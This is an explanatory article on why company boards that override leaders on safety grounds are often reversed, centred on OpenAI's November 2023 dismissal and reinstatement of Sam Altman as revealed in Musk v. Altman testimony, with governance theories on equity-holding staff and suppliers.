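# Why boards that remove or restrain company leaders on safety grounds are reversed, and what lets such a decision stand

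## What a safety override is and who can undo it

A safety override is a decision by a company's overseer to stop an activity or remove a leader on grounds of safety or ethics, against the wishes of management. The overseer is whichever body has the right to make that decision, usually the board of directors, but it can also be a trust, a board committee or a public authority. A reversal happens when the people affected by an override undo it. It can be legal, as when owners vote out the directors, or practical, as when the directors give in because the company would otherwise collapse. In the best-known example, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to his return within five days.

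### The board and the people who appoint it

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law sets the usual pattern. Shareholders own the company, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice the board appoints a chief executive, who builds the rest of the organisation. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove them at any time, with or without a reason.

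Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who looks after other people's interests. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, describes two of them. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for oneself. Care means becoming properly informed before deciding. If most directors have no conflict of interest and meet both standards, courts will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out to be unwise. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule. It covers hiring and firing executives, so a court is unlikely to overturn a board's dismissal of a chief executive.

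In an ordinary company, however, fiduciary duty limits what directors may do for the public at shareholders' expense. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis says, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation.

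The public benefit corporation exists to loosen this constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI's business and its competitor Anthropic both have this form. Few people can enforce this requirement. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%.

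Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A company in need of cash had accepted financing that would raise two investors' ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook concluded that this standard does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect the ruling to give significant protection to boards that act on good information, without conflicts and with a rational purpose. (Simmerman also helped to design Anthropic's governance.)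 The dispute concerned financing, not a dangerous product, so it bears only indirectly on overrides. It suggests that a board could halt a profitable activity for the public's sake and survive a lawsuit, though the same latitude would protect a board that chose to continue.

When a nonprofit controls a business, the nonprofit appoints the business's directors and investors cannot vote them out. The nonprofit itself has no shareholders. Its board owes its duties to the charitable purpose, and typically only the nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce them, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's business since 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company's shares after a reorganisation in October 2025, but it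 appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain, only the Foundation can appoint these directors, but others can also remove them. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model through its Safety and Security Committee.

A trust can serve a similar purpose by holding a special class of share. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share that carries no claim on profits but elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders own another special share, with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Delaware law gives the trust's directors some protection, because only the class of shareholders that elected a director can remove that director without cause. Investors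 may still be able to get around this protection, because Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes terms under which a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this provision a failsafe, while others call it a kill switch.

### Pay that depends on the company's future

None of these legal arrangements covers the staff, who have an unusual amount at stake in AI companies. Equity pay consists of shares or profit units, and its worth depends on the company's future value. Young companies rely on it because they have little cash and banks hesitate to lend to them. At OpenAI, it averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The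 nearest precedent among large technology start-ups, Google before it went public, paid about a sixth of that after adjustment for inflation.

This equity vests, meaning that employees come to own it in portions as they continue to work for the company. They usually wait twelve months for the first portion. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. Employees have a reason to stay in their jobs until their equity vests, and after that they have a reason to care about the company's value whether they stay or not.

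Even vested shares are hard to turn into cash while a company is private, because no stock exchange trades them. Employees therefore depend on tender offers, in which they can sell some of their equity to investors or, as the news site Technical.ly notes, back to the company. The company decides who may take part. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. An override shortly before such a sale can cost employees a lot of money, because it may lower the price or cause the buyer to withdraw.

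Equity pay also changes the risks staff are willing to take. *Amoral Drift* contrasts employees on salary alone, who do best when the company is stable, with employees who hold equity and stand to gain from riskier and more profitable choices. An overseer who wants to slow a company down would find the salaried group easier to persuade. This argument about incentives does not establish what any particular employee wants.

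### Formal authority and practical control

A board's formal authority is its legal right to decide. Practical control is the ability to determine what happens, whoever holds the legal right. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed a theory of how one party can hold formal authority while another has practical control, which they call "real authority". One of their examples is a board and its management.

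In the model, the board learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E, and management does so with probability e. If the board is informed, it picks the project it prefers. Otherwise, it approves whatever an informed management proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. Management therefore has practical control with probability (1 − E) × e. As an invented example, if the board is informed in 20% of cases and management in 90%, management's proposal prevails 72% of the time, although the board could lawfully have rejected it each time. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift control further towards subordinates, and part-time directors of a fast-moving company are likely to face both.

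This helps explain why boards seldom override management, but it is less useful for explaining why an override collapses afterward. The model is mainly about information, and in its basic version subordinates have no reason to quit, because the superior never picks a project that leaves them worse off. Aghion and Tirole mention quitting only in a variant where the superior's choice may seriously harm the subordinate, as an override does for many employees. A 1951 definition by Herbert Simon, which they quote in a footnote, is more relevant to this problem. Simon held that workers accept a boss's authority only for orders within a certain range, their "area of acceptance".

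Suppose a software company has five directors and 200 employees. On Friday the directors vote to dismiss the chief executive. On Monday 180 employees announce that they will resign unless the chief executive returns. The dismissal is legally valid, and no court would set it aside. But the directors cannot write the software themselves or replace 180 specialists before the customers leave. They still have formal authority over the company, but it may soon have nothing to sell. The outcome depends largely on whether the employees would really resign, and in particular on whether they have other jobs to go to.

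### Four routes to a reversal

The people whom an override affects can undo it in four ways:

- Staff leave, or threaten to leave.
- Investors withhold money that the company or its employees were counting on.
- A supplier withholds a necessary input, or hires the staff.
- Owners change the rules or replace the overseers.

Only the last of these changes the overseer's formal authority. The other three leave its legal rights intact but make using them so damaging that the overseer reverses its own decision. They also reinforce one another. Employees' threat to resign, for example, carries more weight once a supplier has offered them all jobs, as Microsoft did at OpenAI, where it was also a major investor and provided the computing power.

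The clearest example of the owners' route is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Its independent directors had the right to override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would stop licensing sales in Israel. A year later, according to Fried and Reiter's legal paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to continue permanently. Lawyers can try to close this route in advance by drafting better terms, but they have no comparable way to make engineers come to work.

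### How the cases came to light

OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's are prominent because their disputes became public and ended badly for the overseers. Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, had no safety mission, but the mechanics are comparable because its employees mobilised on behalf of a dismissed chief executive. Cases that become known through public disputes are a poor sample, since an override that nobody resisted leaves little trace. For about two decades before 2021, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their conflicts privately, and nobody outside can say how often the directors prevailed. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies that have ever given self-appointed overseers power over investors, OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic, so serious trouble at two of them does not establish a failure rate.

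The public record probably makes reversals look more common than they are. But it also omits overseers who foresaw a revolt and kept quiet, which distorts it in the other direction. The known cases can therefore show how a reversal works, but not how likely one is.

The cases also involve different kinds of dispute. The OpenAI board complained publicly of Altman's lack of candour, and Fried and Reiter write only that it acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The dispute at Ben & Jerry's was political, and the one at Market Basket concerned a chief executive's accountability to the board. Employees who rebel when a board removes a leader for lack of candour might react differently if directors showed them evidence that a product was about to hurt people, but none of these cases tests that.

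There are four competing explanations for these reversals. *Amoral Drift* attributes them to "superstakeholders", employee groups or suppliers that are indispensable to a company and also hold a large stake in its profits. Fried and Reiter blame "mission guardians", self-appointed overseers who may place the mission above investors' interests and who, because they answer to nobody, go too far and provoke a backlash. A third explanation is that overrides fail when overseers act before they have their reasons, a successor and enough allies in place. The fourth is that private overseers are too weak whatever they do, and only a public authority can make an override hold, because staff and investors cannot escape its orders by moving to another company.

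## How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman and was reversed, November 2023

For two years, most of the public record of what happened at OpenAI between 16 and 22 November 2023 came from press reports with anonymous sources. Sworn evidence then emerged from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, a federal court unsealed much of that material in January 2026, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard testimony in April and May 2026. The evidence confirms much of the early reporting and corrects some of it. But the witnesses were defending their own conduct, so the messages they sent one another during the crisis are often better evidence than their later explanations.

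### The board's powers and its six members

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise capital, capped investors' returns, and kept the company under the nonprofit board's control. In its announcement of Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) described the board as the governing body for all its activities. The independent directors held no equity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought this structure could resist investor pressure. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

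Microsoft, the largest investor, put $13 billion into OpenAI's for-profit company over five years, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. It had no board seat but had strong contractual rights. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, the 2023 terms let Microsoft use nearly everything OpenAI developed, place up to 20 of its own employees there, and take 49% of the profits until outside investors had received their capped returns. The main exception to its right of use was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would match people in every subject. With these rights, Microsoft could expect to keep using OpenAI's existing technology even if OpenAI collapsed.

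In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the six could not agree on replacements. Toner testified that Altman stalled on candidates with expertise in AI safety and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups.

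Those vacancies made the removal possible. Sutskever said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered it for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board had six members, so he and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove Altman.

### How four directors reached the decision

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman. Sutskever discussed them with the three independent directors, who asked for supporting material. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send the memo to Altman because he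 thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

Press accounts in 2023 often cast Sutskever as leading a revolt. According to the testimony, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, played a larger part. Sutskever said that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman directly, in which Murati objected to constant panic and shifting priorities. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

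The independent directors already had several grievances. Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She told the court she was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. The directors also discovered that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, although he was supposedly an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. The directors had agreed that no director should be closely involved with a company training advanced models to compete with OpenAI's, but D'Angelo's company only used models that others had trained. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

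Sutskever did not speak to several of the people the memo named as witnesses, and some of its claims rested on Murati's word alone. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also said the removal process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

### From the announcement to a second interim chief

Field reports that on 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document ending Altman's employment and making Murati interim chief executive. Most accounts date the decision to Friday 17 November, when the board carried it out. Around noon that day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement would soon follow.

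The directors' announcement gave only one reason for removing Altman, and no examples. After what they called a deliberative review, they had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, and they had lost confidence in him.

The directors also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers left the same day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years; and Aleksander Madry, who headed a team evaluating potential risks from AI. Madry's exit is an early sign that the staff did not divide neatly into a safety camp behind the board and a commercial camp behind Altman.

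Microsoft had at most a few minutes' warning of Altman's removal, according to press reports at the time. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know of the decision beforehand and learned of it when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor. He asked the directors for specifics but never got an explanation he thought sufficient. He suspected that jealousy played a part and called the board's handling of it "amateur city".

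The board's plan relied on Murati, who turned against it almost at once. She testified that Altman had created "chaos" and had at times deceived her, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She feared that the company would fall apart. She also complained that the board had not followed a transparent process that people could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

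Toner puts more of the blame on Murati. She said Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, yet would not tell her own team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. According to Toner, Murati waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising "that she was the wind". Both accounts can be true, since Murati could have made the decision more credible to the staff, and the directors had announced her appointment without making sure that she would.

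Altman and Brockman were free to talk to anyone. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". This evidence is second-hand, but if the reports were accurate, staff were getting a vivid account from one side while the board kept to its short announcement.

The directors' most damaging remark came in a meeting with the executive team. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in even blunter terms, that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these were not such circumstances.

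Toner's position had some basis in OpenAI's founding documents. The nonprofit's stated duty was to humanity rather than to the company, and OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. But employees took the remark to mean that a director was prepared to see their workplace disappear.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, that he was very unhappy about the idea, and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. In a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported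 a merger.

The directors were also negotiating with Altman about a return. He and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours from Sunday evening, 19 November, which give the clearest picture of how the talks broke down. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept a new arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Murati told Altman that the directors had explained their reasons to her and were convinced that he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She replied that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and that it would not be her. By then she had used her position as interim chief to rehire him, and she told him that D'Angelo knew.

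The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a statement on Sunday, the directors stood by their decision to remove Altman and added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no example.

### Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter

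The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues. Late Sunday night in California, Nadella announced that the two men would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team. Microsoft also said it would offer jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

Nadella told the court that he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Honouring the offer in full might have meant paying employees for their equity. In a text exchange with Altman and Nadella, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put that cost at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. The offer achieved its purpose without anyone moving to Microsoft, so the company's willingness to pay was never tested.

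On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter telling the board that the way it had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company" and that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. They complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, had replaced Murati within two days, and had told executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later confirmed in testimony that Toner had said something similar.

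The signatories warned that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, and then that they would do so imminently unless the board met three demands:

- All the current directors had to resign.
- The board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, and the letter suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had previously sat on OpenAI's board.
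- Altman and Brockman had to get their jobs back.

The first reports on Monday gave about 505 signatures. The number then rose to about 700, and later to 738 of some 770 employees, or 96%. Among retrospective accounts, Field gives more than 750, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 of about 770. People kept adding their names, so these figures may come from different times. All the later figures put support above 90%, but they do not show how many people would have left, because signing committed nobody to resign. Employees may have signed out of loyalty, financial interest, frustration with the board's silence or pressure from colleagues.

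Murati's name came first on the letter. In their text messages, Altman asked her whether they should send it to the board yet, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Many employees may have signed of their own accord, but Altman and Murati, the board's first choice to replace him, were both involved in how the letter was used.

Murati was wrong about the letter's effect, partly because Sutskever signed it on Monday. He had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier, and now publicly regretted his part in the board's actions. Early that morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were close to getting the board to resign and that Sutskever had signed. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He had not foreseen the revolt, and said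 in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### The settlement of 21 and 22 November

After Sutskever changed sides, three of the four remaining directors still supported the removal. They could outvote him, and nobody had the legal power to replace them, but they gave in. OpenAI announced an agreement late on Tuesday 21 November in California, when it was already 22 November on the East Coast, so sources give both dates.

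Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Three of the four directors who had approved the dismissal, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

The employees had wanted every director to resign, but D'Angelo stayed. The old board also got Altman to agree that he and Brockman would not immediately rejoin the board and that the events would be independently investigated. These terms could have preserved some of the override's purpose if the new directors were willing to supervise Altman closely. According to Heath, McCauley said in her deposition that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and that she questioned whether Taylor could be impartial about him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

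Witnesses disagree about how hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the previous leadership, according to People Matters. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI and made plans to hire its staff in case that failed (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Messages from that week suggest that Nadella played a more active role than this. Altman's texts to Murati describe Nadella as negotiating on Altman's side and turning down a proposal from D'Angelo. Murati wrote that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". The jury also saw messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed who should join the new board. Nadella took part in the bargaining while offering jobs to everyone the directors needed, though he may never have issued a demand.

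### Whether the removal was about safety

Several people with access to the board's reasoning said at the time or soon afterwards that safety was not the cause. The announcement of 17 November cited only a lack of candour. The next day, Lightcap told staff in a memo that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Shear wrote that he had checked before taking the job, and that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

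The independent investigation reached a similar conclusion. A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the announcement of 17 November accurately described the board's reasons.

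The firm criticised the old board for acting on a shortened timetable, giving key stakeholders no notice, and neither completing a full inquiry nor letting Altman respond. The directors believed removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilise OpenAI. KION quotes Taylor as saying they had acted in good faith.

WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion in removing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that his removal was not warranted, which is a stronger claim, because a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive it is not obliged to dismiss.

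The public has only OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, and the board that commissioned the review would not have existed without Altman's return. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened, and that this concerned her more than anything else about the affair. Zilis is not a neutral critic, because she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has four children with him.

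The former directors' testimony makes the picture more complicated. Toner described a pattern of behaviour, with no single cause, that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley was more specific. Under questioning, she confirmed that six matters had contributed to the decision or deepened the directors' concerns:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
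- He had said that a safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
- He had not disclosed that a test version of GPT-4 had gone out in India without the panel's review.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
- He had misrepresented the legal department as saying that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the panel's review.

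The lawyer asked McCauley only about Altman's "representation" that the panel had approved the GPT-4 enhancements, and she answered that it was a factor. She did not say in this exchange that the representation was false. Her other answers were also brief replies to leading questions, and she had her own decision to defend. Even so, four of the six matters involve safety reviews or safety expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety had nothing to do with the removal.

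Some of the underlying facts were uncertain, including those behind the GPT-4 Turbo claim. Sutskever had relied on Murati for the claim when he put it in his memo. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. Murati said that her concerns were "completely management related". Altman spoke of misunderstandings and, Wang reports, told the court that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

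The denials and the testimony are compatible if the directors doubted Altman's honesty, including about safety procedures, without believing that any particular product was dangerous. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, argued that such doubts could still justify a dismissal. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely saying that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be safe.

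On this evidence, the directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted what he told them, including on some safety matters. The case therefore narrowly meets the definition of a safety override. The directors asked employees to accept the loss of a popular leader based on one sentence about candour, without citing a specific danger that removing him would protect against.

### Who left and what the board lost

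The concessions the old board had won lasted less than four months. In March 2024, after WilmerHale reported, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also added three directors with experience of running large organisations: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then head of the delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

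Those measures addressed some of the old directors' complaints, but the people who had made them were leaving. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded another AI company. Pachocki, who had resigned in protest at Altman's removal and then returned, succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Murati left that September (Fortune, 2024) and also started her own company. She testified that her problems with Altman had persisted after his return. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only D'Angelo still had a role in governing OpenAI.

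The board also lost safety expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. During 2024, OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risks, including Campbell's, and she left. Her testimony does not establish that the reversal led OpenAI to dissolve the teams. She described a shift from research towards commercial products over several years, and the old board might not have stopped it.

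The nonprofit board kept its formal power to control the company and dismiss the chief executive, but everyone now knew that its dismissal of Altman had been reversed. At the trial, Musk's lawyers raised a podcast interview in which Altman, according to California Insider, said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure of its own kind. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

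## The view that staff and suppliers with equity hold the real power

One explanation for the defeat of OpenAI's board is that its structure protected it from shareholders but not from employees and Microsoft. Both had a claim on future profits, and the company could not operate without them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reaches this view by revising an older theory of how shareholders push ethical companies towards profit.

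### How a takeover makes a clean company dirty

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) set out the older theory in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They use "amoral drift" to mean listed companies' tendency to abandon social commitments even when most shareholders support them.

In Hart and Zingales's example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 by causing pollution that costs other people $60. The clean option is better for society, because $150 minus $60 leaves only $90. They assume that shareholders care about harm when they feel responsible for it. With these figures, a shareholder votes for the clean option if a dollar of harm to others matters more to them than about 83 cents of profit. Suppose most shareholders feel this way, so the board chooses the clean option. If the company has 100 shares, each is then worth $1.

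A bidder who cares only about money now offers $1.20 for every share, however many shareholders accept. The bidder adds that, after gaining a majority, it will force out anyone who refused at $1.10. (Hart and Zingales give only the range for these two prices.) Each shareholder then has two possibilities to consider:

- If the bid fails, someone who sold has $1.20 and can buy the share back for $1.
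- If the bid succeeds, someone who sold has $1.20 and someone who refused gets $1.10.

Shareholders make more money by selling in both cases. No small shareholder's decision is likely to affect the outcome, so none feels responsible for it. The bidder pays $120 for the company, switches to the dirty method and makes $30. As a result, even shareholders who would have voted against the pollution sell to a bidder who pollutes. A board that foresees such a bid has a reason to choose the dirty method first.

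Nobody has a matching reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would pay $150 for something that would then be worth $100.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has weakened this mechanism. Delaware courts have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Companies can also adopt "poison pills", defences that in effect require a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), they also describe shareholders who press companies to do things that may lower the companies' market value. Shareholders are therefore a less dependable force for profit than the takeover example suggests.

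### From shareholders to superstakeholders

A founder who fears amoral drift can keep extra votes, write the mission into the charter, or install like-minded directors who choose their own successors. *Amoral Drift* points out that all these measures take power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI went especially far, since no bidder could buy control of its nonprofit board.

But OpenAI needed scarce engineers and enormous computing power, and it paid for them partly with claims on its future profits. The chapter calls the people and companies that received these claims superstakeholders. They want profit as much as any shareholder does, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labor or computing power. The chapter concludes that AI companies "may have solved for the wrong variable" by concentrating on shareholders.

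The employees' stakes were rising fast in value. In February 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital finished buying shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the November 2023 crisis, according to press reports that the chapter cites, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero.

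Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly consisted of credit for its cloud computing service, and Altman had told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft also had a reason to act quickly, because its share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke.

### Why equity and indispensability work together

A passive shareholder can complain, sue or sell, but none of these stops the work. If an investment fund sells its shares in protest, another fund buys them, but the company may find nobody to replace engineers who leave.

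Engineers paid only a salary can also stop work, but they have less reason to than colleagues with equity. Suppose that releasing a model early has an even chance of tripling a company's value or bankrupting it. An engineer without shares gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses a job if the company fails. A colleague with $2 million in shares has an even chance of ending up with $6 million or nothing, an average of $3 million. An overseer who cancels the release therefore protects the first engineer's job but costs the second an expected $1 million. Many people would still refuse to gamble most of their savings this way, but equity makes the gamble more tempting.

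In this account, superstakeholders have power because the company cannot do without them, and their equity gives them a motive to use that power against an overseer. Luigi Zingales also helped develop a theory of where such power comes from. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), he and Raghuram Rajan argued that power in a company comes from access to critical resources as well as from ownership, and that controlling access can be a better way to allocate power than assigning ownership.

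Rajan and Zingales's *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* illustrates the theory with the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to limit the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors still owned the agency, but they had lost a sizeable part of the business. Colleagues and clients had built their work around Saatchi's talents and would have been much less productive without him, so he kept his power over them after he left.

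OpenAI depended on servers and engineering skill, and its board controlled neither. Microsoft owned the servers, and the engineers could take their skill elsewhere. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so employees who accepted its job offer could probably have continued much of their work there, which left the directors with little to withhold from them.

In this theory, equity can also discourage a revolt. Rajan and Zingales describe shares that vest over time as "glue". Someone with a large unvested grant has a strong reason to want an override undone, but would lose the grant by resigning. The threat to resign becomes much more believable if another employer will make up the loss, so it mattered whether Microsoft would pay for the OpenAI employees' equity.

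Rajan and Zingales think Saatchi's board should have acted much earlier. Besides appointing and paying top managers, directors could have helped decide who reported to whom and which clients each person saw, so that the business depended less on one man. An AI company's overseers could similarly get to know its research leaders and ensure that access to models and servers does not depend on the chief executive. Rajan and Zingales concede that this much involvement may not be worthwhile. In that case, they expect owners to share profits with employees through equity, which is how a company creates superstakeholders.

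### The need for capital

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) concludes from the turmoil at OpenAI that even creative governance structures struggle to contain the profit motive. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, highlights his point that capital markets produce a race for profits.

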